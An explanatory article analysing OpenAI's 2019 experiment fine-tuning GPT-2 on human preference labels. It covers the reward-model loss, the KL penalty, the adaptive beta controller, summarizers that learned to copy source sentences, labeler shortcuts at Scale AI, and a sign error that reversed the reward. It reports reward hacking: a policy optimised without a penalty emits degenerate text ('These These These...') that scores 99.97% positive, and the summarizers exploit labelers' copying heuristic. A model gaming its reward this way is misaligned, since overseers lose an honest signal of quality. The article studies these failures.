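# Copied summaries and a reversed reward: two failures in OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning of GPT-2 from human preferences

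## How did OpenAI train GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019?

In September 2019 OpenAI published one of the first experiments in training a large language model on human judgments of its output, and two things went wrong. Models trained to summarize news articles and Reddit posts learned to copy whole sentences from them, and the people OpenAI paid to judge the summaries preferred the copies. In a separate task meant to reward cheerful prose, a coding error reversed the training objective, and the model ended up writing fluent, sexually explicit text.

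*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes both failures and the training method. All eight authors worked at OpenAI. They included Alec Radford, who had led the paper introducing GPT-2 earlier that year, and Paul Christiano, who had led a 2017 paper on training agents in simulated environments from human choices.

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model was trained simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text. It generates prose by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating the step. If the prompt is a long post followed by "TL;DR:", the model may produce a rough summary, because summaries tend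 to follow those letters online. Researchers call a pretrained model used this way, with no further training, a zero-shot model. Ziegler and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. OpenAI had not yet released a larger version with 1.5 billion.

### Why the reward came from people

A model that predicts Internet text well does not necessarily write good summaries, and improving them requires a way to measure how good they are. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the model so that its summaries score higher. Much of the earlier work on language used a formula as the measure. The usual formula for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary.

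In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one version of their summarizer on ROUGE alone. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words, up from 38.30 before reinforcement learning. But people found its summaries less readable. Five raters scored each of 100 summaries per version for readability on a scale of 1 to 10. The ROUGE-trained version averaged 4.18, the version without reinforcement learning 6.76, and a third version, trained on a mixture of ROUGE and the original objective, 7.04. One of the ROUGE-trained model's summaries, of a story about a racing driver, scored well above the other versions' summaries on ROUGE but ended in fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races."

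Ziegler and colleagues cite this result as a reason to learn the reward from people instead of relying on such formulas. Each of their training runs produced two million outputs, too many to pay people to read. So they collected between a few thousand and sixty thousand human choices, trained a second network to predict those choices, and used it to score the other outputs.

They also had a safety motive. Earlier work on learning from human preferences had mostly used Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), its summary of the paper, argues that people express complex values in language and that some proposed methods for supervising AI depend on language. One of these methods is debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

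### From four samples to a reward model

Each round of data collection starts with a prompt, x, such as a few sentences from a book. A frozen starting model, the reference model ρ, generates four continuations of it. A labeler working through Scale AI, which supplies paid annotators, picks the best one.

The team had first asked labelers to rate samples from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the samples changed during training. Having labelers choose among samples avoids both problems, and offering four samples instead of two yields more data for the time they spend reading the prompt.

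The reward model, r, learns to predict the choices. It begins as a copy of the reference model, with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a continuation. Training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The four continuations are y₀ to y₃, and y_b is the one the labeler chose. The fraction turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is low when the chosen continuation holds most of the probability. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. That is evidently a slip on the page, since minimising the printed version would give the labelers' favourites the lowest scores.)

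Suppose the reward model gives the four continuations scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 12.12, so the probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The loss is −log 0.61, or 0.50, if the labeler picks the continuation that scored 2, and 3.50 if the labeler picks the one that scored −1. If the reward model gave all four the same score, the loss would be log 4, or 1.39.

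The correction is large when the labeler's choice is surprising. If the labeler picks the continuation that scored 1, the training step pushes that score up with a strength of 0.78 (one minus the continuation's probability). It pushes the score of each other continuation down in proportion to that continuation's probability, so the one that scored 2 gets most of the downward push, 0.61.

Adding the same constant to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the zero point. The team therefore shifted and rescaled the reward model until its scores on the reference model's own text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of +1 then means one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

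To check that a learned reward can stand in for the real one, the team ran a test where they knew the real reward. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then used it in place of human labelers, always choosing the continuation it scored higher. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, a small GPT-2 of 124 million parameters learned to raise the classifier's score nearly as well as it did when trained directly on that score. The team also used this mock sentiment task to study the penalty, the other half of the method.

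### The reward and the penalty

The model in training is the policy, π. It starts as a copy of the reference model, and training adjusts it to earn as much as possible of a modified reward, written R:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log\left(\pi(y|x) \,/\, \rho(y|x)\right)$$

The r term is the reward model's score. The logarithm compares the text's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. If the policy makes a text twenty times likelier than the reference model does, the logarithm is about 3, so about 3β is subtracted from the score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The whole deduction is called the KL penalty, and the coefficient β scales it.

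OpenAI's code applies the penalty for diverging from the reference model token by token, but adds the reward model's score only at the end of the text. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of that code by a company that hosts open-source models, gives a small example in which the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". After one update, the first two tokens of the response are slightly less probable than under the reference model, and the third token's log probability is 0.64 nats higher. The differences in log probability for the three tokens sum to 0.26 nats. Multiplying that sum by β = 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks, gives a penalty of 0.04, so a response that the reward model scores at 0.4 receives a total reward of 0.36.

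Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the model's scores on other kinds of text are unreliable. The penalty also helps define the style tasks. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the penalty that tied the policy to a model of ordinary English, the text became incoherent. In the mock sentiment task, the team trained one policy on the classifier's score alone. In every sample they printed, whatever the prompt, it wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated its output 99.97% likely to be positive. The team also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without reference to natural text.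 That policy scored just as high but still wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for problems such as simulated robot control and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the current policy and making the ones that did better than expected more probable. It clips the objective, which removes the incentive to change the probability of any single choice by more than about 20% in one update.

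### What the best policy looks like

For a given reward and a given β, the policy that earns the most has a known form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Take every text that the reference model could write, multiply its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on training language models, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". The derivation is short. Write Z for the rescaling constant, the sum of ρ·exp(r/β) over all texts. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

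$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{opt}})$$

The left side is the average modified reward. On the right, log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. So the average is highest when the KL term is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

Suppose text A is ten times as probable as text B under the reference model, but B's score is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best policy still writes A 3.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.5, it writes A only 1.35 times as often, and with β = 0.25, it writes B 5.5 times as often as A. The smaller β is, the more the score outweighs the reference model's probabilities. As β approaches zero, the formula predicts that the policy will write only the highest-scoring text, which roughly matches the repeated string in the experiment without a penalty.

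The reference model ρ influences the best policy at any positive β. If ρ gives a text almost no probability, the text needs a very high score before the best policy is likely to write it, whereas fluent text on an unusual subject needs a much lower score.

PPO only approximates this policy. In the mock sentiment task, the team could estimate the optimum by drawing many samples from ρ and reweighting each by exp(r/β). After two million continuations, as in their main experiments, their policies still earned much less reward than the optimum for a given KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

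### How OpenAI set the price

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, and that made them hard to compare. For the style tasks the team therefore chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

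When the policy's KL divergence is above the target, β rises and pulls the policy back. When the divergence is below the target, β falls. If the target is 10 nats and the measured value is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, the maximum for one step. At that rate, β takes about 35 steps to double.

Schulman and colleagues had tried a similar rule in PPO. It doubled or halved β whenever the KL divergence differed from its target by a factor of more than 1.5. That divergence compared the policy before and after a single update, so the rule limited the size of each step. The 2019 controller instead uses the total divergence from the frozen reference model.

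The KL targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Ten nats allows the policy to move far from the reference model. At that target, a typical 24-token continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference model, or about 1.5 times per token. Lambert reports that practitioners have since moved to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty in many recipes for reasoning models, where the reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

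### Labeling before training or during it

In offline data collection, the team gathered all the labels beforehand on samples from the reference model, ρ, and trained the reward model once. That reward model then had to score text from a policy that kept moving away from ρ. In online data collection, the team instead kept sampling from the current policy, sent the samples to Scale while training ran, and refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. Each refit started again from ρ and made a single pass through all the labels collected so far.

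After the initial batch, the schedule called for three quarters of the remaining labels to be collected by halfway through a run. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. OpenAI says a batch of answers usually took about 30 minutes to come back, which left little time to check the labelers' work. Collecting labels during training proved important for the summaries but made no visible difference to the style tasks.

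### The four tasks

| Task | Prompt | Output | What labelers had to pick | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32–64 tokens from a book | 24 tokens | The most positive and happy continuation | β adjusted to reach 10 nats |
| Descriptiveness | 32–64 tokens from a book | 24 tokens | The most vividly descriptive continuation | β adjusted to reach 6 nats |
| TL;DR | Reddit post, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | β fixed at 0.03 |
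| CNN/Daily Mail | News article, up to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary | β fixed at 0.1 |

For the two style tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 in the ordinary way on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so the reference model for those tasks already wrote like a book. In all four tasks, they also adjusted the reference model's probabilities slightly to favour its likelier words, which improves sample quality.

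During training, outputs that did not end cleanly got a fixed reward of −1. In the style tasks, these were continuations with no period between the 16th and 24th tokens. Rewards were normalised, so −1 was a moderate penalty, one standard deviation below the reference model's average.

### The style tasks worked

Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons, collected offline, to the zero-shot model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The test used 1,024 book excerpts that the models had not trained on. For each excerpt, labelers saw two continuations from each model in random order, and the majority of three labelers decided the winner.

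Training on more comparisons barely improved the results. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness against a model trained on 20,000. Against a model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected online, it won 50% and 48% of the time, respectively.

The comparison with the mock task is better evidence of the value of asking people. The sentiment model trained on human choices beat the one trained on the Amazon review classifier 77% of the time, and the printed samples suggest why. Given a passage in which a character starts an anecdote about a local politician, the policy trained on the classifier produced "I love that story. You should read it again", which is positive but sounds like a product review. The policy trained on human choices continued the scene, praising the politician's "great smile" and "great sense of humor".

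The 88% and 86% figures call for caution because the same pool of labelers trained and evaluated the models. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", since a high score may mean only that the policy has learned the labelers' quirks. They also left error bars off their comparison of different amounts of data because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. Hugging Face later rebuilt the method and got learning curves almost identical to those of OpenAI's released code on both style tasks, though it had to replace some of the original data, which OpenAI had lost. This is good evidence that the training procedure does what the paper describes, but it doesn't show whether other readers would agree with the labelers, because Hugging Face compared rewards and did not repeat the human evaluation.

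## What did the summarizers learn to do?

The style tasks needed only a few thousand human choices. For summarization, OpenAI collected up to 60,000 per model, and the resulting model wrote most of its summaries by copying sentences from the source.

### The data and the competing models

One dataset, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts whose writers added a short summary under the letters "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Michael Völske and colleagues collected it in 2017. The other, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with the brief highlights that the two sites published alongside them. These human-written texts serve as the reference summaries.

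Ziegler and colleagues prompted the models with the source text followed by "TL;DR:". During training, any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens received a fixed penalty for not ending cleanly.

The main model started as zero-shot GPT-2 and learned from 60,000 four-way comparisons, which labelers made while it trained. Five different labelers each answered the same query in 5% of cases, so the comparisons cover about 50,000 distinct sets of four summaries. The model never trained on the reference summaries.

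The team compared the preference-trained model with the zero-shot model and with a supervised model. The supervised model is GPT-2 trained to predict the reference summaries, in one pass through the whole training set. A combined model started from the supervised one and then went through preference training as well. The last baseline, lead-3, needs no training because it copies the first three sentences of the source. The team cut off its output in the same way as the models' summaries, so it occasionally has only two sentences.

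### How much they copied

Ziegler and colleagues counted a sentence as copied if it also appeared in the source, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The preference-trained model copied 71% of its sentences on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. According to figures OpenAI published with the paper, the zero-shot model copied about 4% and 8%, and the people who wrote the reference summaries copied about 1% and 3%. Summaries that copy sentences are called extractive, and those that reword the source are called abstractive. Some earlier summarizers had a built-in copying mechanism, but nothing in this network's design favoured copying.

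The 71% is probably an undercount, because a sentence copied with one word missing counts as new. In one printed sample, based on a Reddit post about the singer Emma Blackery, the model reproduces four of the post's sentences in order but drops a word from one of them, turning "complicated technical death metal" into "technical death metal".

The combined model copied far less, 6% on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Preference training still roughly doubled its copying, since the supervised model it started from copied 3% and 16%. The TL;DR result is a little puzzling, because the zero-shot and supervised models copied equally rarely before preference training, but afterwards the first copied 71% of its sentences and the second 6%. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the labelers' choices evidently did not lead to wholesale copying from every starting point.

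### Where the copied sentences came from

On news articles, the model mostly repeated the opening. Its summary began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time. On TL;DR, the figure was only 28.3%, so most of the copied text there came from further down the post.

The team also checked whether the model copied useless openings. They picked out Reddit posts that began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so", and news articles with a colon in the first three words, such as one starting "Winner: Simon Wood". The model almost never copied these openings.

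| Texts summarized | Zero-shot | Preference-trained | Supervised | Supervised, then preference-trained | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit posts (30,000) | 1.3% | 28.3% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Reddit posts with a preamble (3,762) | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All news articles (13,368) | 10.4% | 77.6% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| News articles with a preamble (297) | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

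*How often a summary began with the first three words of its source.*

This is why Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". The printed samples also show the skipping. All three Reddit summaries from the preference-trained model start after the post's opening sentence, while two of the three news summaries start at the first word.

The zero-shot model, which had learned nothing from labelers, also skips preambles, so this behavior doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognise a poor opening. On the 297 news articles with a preamble, the percentages imply that the zero-shot model failed to skip it about three times and the preference-trained model about four times.

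The formula for the best policy shows how the trained model could skip greetings even with a very crude reward. Suppose the reward model gave every copied summary the same bonus. The best policy would multiply the zero-shot model's probability for each of those summaries by the same factor. The odds of copying "Hi everyone" rather than the third sentence would not change, and since the zero-shot model seldom opens with a greeting, neither would the trained one. The paper acknowledges that the authors could not establish that their reward model did anything more sophisticated than reward copying.

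### One article, five summaries

The paper prints every model's summary of a CNN/Daily Mail article about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental solar-powered plane. In the table, text in quotation marks is the original wording and the rest is paraphrase.

| Source of the summary | Summary |
|---|---|
| Human reference | A solar plane trying to be the first to circle the world without fuel is stuck in China. It aims to show what renewable energy can do. |
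| Zero-shot | Bad weather has kept the plane on the ground in China for two weeks. |
| Preference-trained | The article's first two sentences, word for word. They report that the weather has grounded the plane in China, and that a planned overnight stop in Chongqing has lasted two and a half weeks. |
| Supervised | Weather has grounded the plane in China. It left Abu Dhabi on March 9. It is trying to show what renewable energy can do. |
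| Supervised, then preference-trained | The plane has been stuck in China for two and a half weeks, on an attempt to circle the world without fuel. "The team, which includes Bertrand Piccard, is taking turns flying the single-seater." It left Abu Dhabi on March 9 and has flown through Oman. |

The copied summary is accurate and easy to read, though it leaves out the flight's purpose. The combined model's summary includes more but garbles a detail about the pilots and team. In the article, Piccard and one other pilot take turns, and the team has more than 60 members. The summary also names only Oman, although the plane had already crossed India and Myanmar.

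Lead-3 would very probably have produced the same two sentences as the preference-trained model here, because the article's third sentence is 38 words long and would not have fit.

### What labelers preferred, and what ROUGE favoured

As in the style tasks, three labelers decided each of 1,024 test cases per comparison by majority vote. This time they saw one summary from each model and had the same instructions as in training. The next table shows these results with the other measures. Each cell gives TL;DR first and CNN/Daily Mail second.

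| Model | Sentences copied | Average ROUGE | Accurate summaries out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the preference-trained model to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4% / 8% | 10.6 / 20.6 | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 11.9 / 31.1 | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised, then preference-trained | 6% / 30% | 12.5 / 31.6 | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Preference-trained | 71% / 98% | 11.2 / 28.7 | 26 / 29 | n/a |
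| Lead-3 | all | 11.8 / 31.6 | not checked | 45% / 40% |
| Human reference | 1% / 3% | n/a | not checked | 96% / 84% |

Labelers preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the human reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrisome, and OpenAI's researchers thought the reference summaries were better. Lead-3 also beat the references, 97% and 89% of the time.

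After 60,000 human comparisons and two million practice summaries, the preference-trained model still lost to lead-3, a rule that can be written in one line of code. Labelers preferred the model's summaries in only 45% of comparisons on TL;DR and 40% on CNN/Daily Mail.

The ROUGE scores almost reverse the labelers' preferences. The average in the table combines overlap in single words, overlap in two-word phrases and the longest sequence of words that both summaries share in order. The combined model scored highest of OpenAI's models on both datasets, and the preference-trained model scored below the supervised one. Yet labelers chose the preference-trained model over the combined one about three-quarters of the time or more, and they chose lead-3 over the combined model 75% of the time on TL;DR and 85% on CNN/Daily Mail.

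ROUGE hardly separates the models on TL;DR. Every score lies between 10 and 13, probably because Reddit users' own summaries are so idiosyncratic. For example, the full reference summary for the Emma Blackery post is "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

### The accuracy check

The authors judged whether each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles made only statements that the source supported. The preference-trained model's summaries met this standard for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, the supervised model's for 8 and 19, and the zero-shot model's for 6 and 6. When the supervised and combined models reworded the source, they often swapped names or fused sentences into claims that were not in the source.

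Thirty texts make a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. On TL;DR, a standard 95% interval runs from 70% to 95% for the preference-trained model and from 14% to 44% for the supervised model. On CNN/Daily Mail, the intervals are 83% to 99% and 46% to 78%. But the difference between the supervised and combined models could easily be chance. The people who built the models also judged the summaries, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which model had written which summary.

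This check covers only false statements, so a summary can pass it and still be poor. In one Reddit post from the samples, the writer argues that nobody yet knows why some voting machines' records disagreed with the reported tallies, and gives a made-up example after "E.g." The preference-trained model copied the example, starting just after the "E.g.", and ran out of room mid-sentence. Nearly every word comes from the post, but a reader would mistake the invented example for a report of what happened and miss the writer's point.

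### How far to trust the numbers

With 1,024 articles per comparison, the chance error in a win rate is about three percentage points either way. The large gaps and the loss to lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail exceed that margin, but the 45% win rate on TL;DR is only just outside it.

Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure it here or for the style tasks. They seem to have compared single runs, since repeating an online run means paying for fresh labels.

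Training on more comparisons didn't consistently produce summaries that labelers preferred. On TL;DR, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but to the one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. On CNN/Daily Mail, they preferred the 60,000 model to the 30,000 model in 62% of cases, but to the 15,000 model in only 47%. The sampling of articles can't account for swings like these. They probably come from differences between runs, or between the labelers working at the time.

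The paper claims that adding labels brought significant gains up to 60,000 on both datasets. Its ROUGE scores support that on TL;DR, where the average rises from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 as the number of labels increases. They don't support it on CNN/Daily Mail, where the averages are 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7 in the same order, and the model with the fewest labels scored highest.

The case for online data collection is somewhat better. In 64% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/Daily Mail, labelers preferred the online model to one trained on 60,000 comparisons collected offline. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR and does not explain the difference.) The online model also led by about three points of ROUGE on CNN/Daily Mail, but according to a footnote this gap may be "largely noise". The offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries, which suggests that it copied less.

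The copying is better supported than any of these comparisons, because the effect is very large and appeared on both datasets, in separate runs. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have reproduced it.

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, who rebuilt the style tasks for Hugging Face in 2023, also tried a summarization run with OpenAI's original code. The reward went up, as it should, but they found the "smart copier" behaviour difficult to reproduce. They called the training "brittle" and judged from the sample summaries that the model had somehow overfitted. The run took almost four days on a machine that cost about $31 an hour to rent, roughly $3,000 in total, and they did not pursue it.

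This is weak evidence against the original finding because the conditions were very different. OpenAI's released code supports only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and collecting labels offline, whereas the copying model had 774 million parameters and trained on labels collected online. The data had changed as well. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, shuyuthriving asked on Hugging Face's site for the Reddit training file that OpenAI had used and was told it was no longer available. Hugging Face published a successful reproduction on Reddit summaries in 2024, but it reproduced OpenAI's 2020 follow-up study, which used a different training procedure.

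## Why did the labelers reward copying?

OpenAI's written instructions to labelers didn't mention copying. For Reddit posts, OpenAI asked them to read the text and select the best of several summaries. It defined a good summary as one that is useful, makes sense on its own and "accurately states the important points of the text". The only fault it listed was information "that doesn't appear in the text". For news articles, it also listed quotations "that don't appear verbatim in the article".

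A summary made of copied sentences almost never has either fault, while a reworded one can easily have both. A copied summary can still miss the important points, but this takes the longest to check, because the labeler has to read up to 500 tokens of source text and decide what matters in it.

Labelers also learned the task from about 100 example comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues had answered. The authors write that they told labelers to penalise redundancy as well as inaccuracy. The printed instructions contain nothing about redundancy, so that advice may have come through the examples. But the authors state that they did not tell labelers to penalise copying.

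### Accuracy or speed?

The simplest explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The zero-shot model copied a small share of its sentences, and those sentences were true. Labelers who followed the instructions picked the summaries that contained them, the reward model learned to score such summaries highly, and training made them more common.

The zero-shot model's inaccuracy makes this plausible. If each of its summaries has a 20% chance of being accurate, as OpenAI's check suggests, 41% of sets of four contain no accurate summary and another 41% contain exactly one. So a labeler who followed OpenAI's instructions would often have had only one acceptable choice, which may well have been a copy.

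Accuracy can't easily explain why labelers preferred both the trained model's copies and lead-3 to the human-written summaries. OpenAI's researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and thought they captured the overall message better. A labeler who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to prefer a copy, and one who also considered how well a summary covered the important points should have leaned towards the human-written one.

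This argument is weaker for the news articles. The people who wrote the highlights had the whole article, but OpenAI cut each article to 500 tokens, and labelers seem to have seen the shortened version. If so, a true statement from the end of a long article would have looked invented to them.

The researchers concluded that the labelers were checking for copying instead of judging quality. Labelers want to work quickly, they wrote, and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Finding a sentence in the source takes seconds, while weighing four summaries against the source means reading up to 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labelers checked for copying as a fast test of accuracy, so the rule may have begun as a way of following the instructions.

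The authors inferred this shortcut from the results and don't report catching anyone using it. The model's summary beat the reference on 96% of Reddit posts. With three votes per comparison, each labeler must have chosen it about 88% of the time. If 30% of labelers had always picked the copy and the rest had no preference, it would have won only 72% of comparisons. So either most labelers used the shortcut, or many who read carefully also disliked the reference summaries.

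### Did the labelers share a rule?

The paper contains some evidence on whether the labelers were careless or applying a common standard. Five labelers answered each of the repeated queries, and after the experiments two authors answered 100 of those queries. The table shows how often two people picked the same summary or continuation out of four.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
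| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| An author and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two authors | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

Even Ziegler and colleagues, who knew what they wanted, disagreed with each other on about four queries in ten. They attribute this to the task itself. A labeler often had to choose between flawed summaries, such as one with a false statement and one that left out the main point, and people judging in good faith rank such flaws differently.

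On sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors slightly more often than with one another. On TL;DR, they agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the authors 38% of the time. That gap is only about one and a half times its margin of error, but a simple model of careless labelers gives a stronger test.

Two authors agree on TL;DR 61% of the time, which is 36 points above chance. If each labeler answers as an author would with probability q and otherwise picks at random, an author and a labeler should agree q × 36 points above chance. Two labelers should agree q² × 36 points above chance, because both have to be answering like authors. Labelers agree with each other 46% of the time, 21 points above chance, so q² is 0.58 and q is 0.76. An author and a labeler should therefore agree about 52% of the time, but the measured rate is 38%, a shortfall about two and a half times its margin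 of error.

The same calculation for sentiment predicts 47%, and the measured rate is 44%, well within the margin. So the sentiment labelers seem to apply the authors' standard with some random errors, while the TL;DR labelers seem to share a standard that differs from the authors'.

The paper contradicts itself about these numbers. Its main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, but the table, which comes from the appendix, gives them as the rates at which two labelers agreed with each other. If the table's two middle rows were swapped by mistake, the model of careless labelers predicts 47% agreement between authors and labelers on TL;DR, one point above the 46% measured. The evidence of a shared rule would then come from the sentiment task, where copying was not an issue.

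The table is probably correct. It separates three kinds of pair, while the main text mentions only two, so a mistake seems more likely in the text. The 38% and 46% figures also have the smaller margins of error, which we would expect if they came from the labelers, who answered far more repeated queries than the authors did.

Even so, the table doesn't show which rule the labelers shared. All 100 queries used text from the reference model, which copied only about 4% of its TL;DR sentences. If each summary had two sentences, about 70% of the sets of four would contain no copied sentence, so labelers couldn't have chosen between those summaries by looking for copies. The labelers may have shared some other habit, such as preferring longer summaries or ones that reused the post's phrases. OpenAI also published no agreement figures for the news articles, where the trained model copied nearly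 everything.

### How Scale AI checked the labels

In November 2019 Scale AI published an account of the project, *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*. The company normally sends each task to several people and holds the finished batch until it has a good idea of how reliable each person is. OpenAI wanted answers in under 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, while its model trained. So Scale AI usually had one person answer each task and sent the answer straight back.

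Scale AI instead checked labelers with hidden benchmark questions. A few trusted labelers answered a sample of the tasks, and when nearly all of them picked the same option, Scale AI made the question a benchmark with that option as the right answer. Its software mixed the benchmarks in with real tasks, sent more benchmarks to anyone whose work seemed to be slipping, and removed freelancers who did badly.

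This system favours questions with an obvious answer, as Scale AI acknowledged, and labelers may be able to spot such an answer by a superficial feature. In the descriptiveness task, the most descriptive continuation was very often the longest, so a labeler who always picked the longest option could pass the benchmarks and earn much more than an honest one. Scale AI noticed because an audit found that quality had dropped and labelers were spending less time on each task. It then added benchmarks in which the longest option was wrong.

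Something similar could have happened with the summaries, though neither company reports it. When three of the four summaries contained false statements and the fourth was a copy, trusted labelers would have easily agreed on the copy. Such sets would have become benchmarks more often than sets of four flawed paraphrases, and a labeler who always chose the copy would have passed them.

The benchmarks also became easier to distinguish from real tasks during training. They came from the reference model's text, so at first nobody could tell the two apart. As the policy changed, its summaries looked less and less like the benchmarks, and a labeler could in principle take care over one kind and rush the other.

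Scale AI says the benchmarks let it guarantee that it never returned work from labelers below its quality threshold. But Ziegler and colleagues report that by the time Scale AI had identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. Ziegler and colleagues blame the fast online setup for their failure to notice and penalise the copying shortcut, and they planned to collect labels in slower batches.

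Slower checks would not necessarily have caught the labelers' shortcut. Scale AI had an alert for when agreement between labelers moved outside its expected range. Random guessing would set it off by lowering agreement, but a shortcut that everyone uses raises agreement and looks like consistency. The descriptiveness episode suggests that time per task was probably the more useful alarm.

Collecting more labels has the same weakness, because a large dataset tends to cancel random errors but not errors that most labelers make in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about tired or distressed labelers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for OpenAI's method.) The paper's account of distress is a hypothesis with no measurements behind it, but the statistical argument applies to any habit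 that labelers share.

Pay may have mattered too. If labelers earned more by working faster, as Scale AI's remark about the longest option implies, they had a reason to look for shortcuts. For the 2020 follow-up, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI paid a small group of contractors a flat hourly rate.

### How a slight preference becomes mostly copying

The labelers' preference for copies did not have to be strong. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the penalty and the starting rate of copying.

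Suppose labelers compare a copied summary with a reworded one. Thirty percent of them always pick the copy. The other 70% read carefully and pick the copy 40% of the time, so they slightly prefer the reworded summary. The copy then wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% of the comparisons.

The reward model learns scores that reproduce that win rate. With two options, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds:

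$$r_{\text{copy}} - r_{\text{reworded}} = \log\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32$$

This gap multiplies the odds of copying by exp(0.32/0.1), or about 25, according to the formula for the best policy with OpenAI's β of 0.1 for news articles. The zero-shot model copied 8.3% of its sentences on news articles, which is odds of about 1 to 11. If we treat that as the chance that a whole summary is a copy, the new odds are about 2.3 to 1, so the policy copies about 70% of the time even though most labelers prefer reworded summaries.

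The result depends heavily on how many labelers use the shortcut:

| Labelers who always pick the copy | Copy wins | Odds of copying multiply by | Copying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 52% | 2.2 | 17% |
| 30% | 58% | 25 | 70% |
| 40% | 64% | 315 | 97% |

*Illustrative figures for β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 8.3%.*

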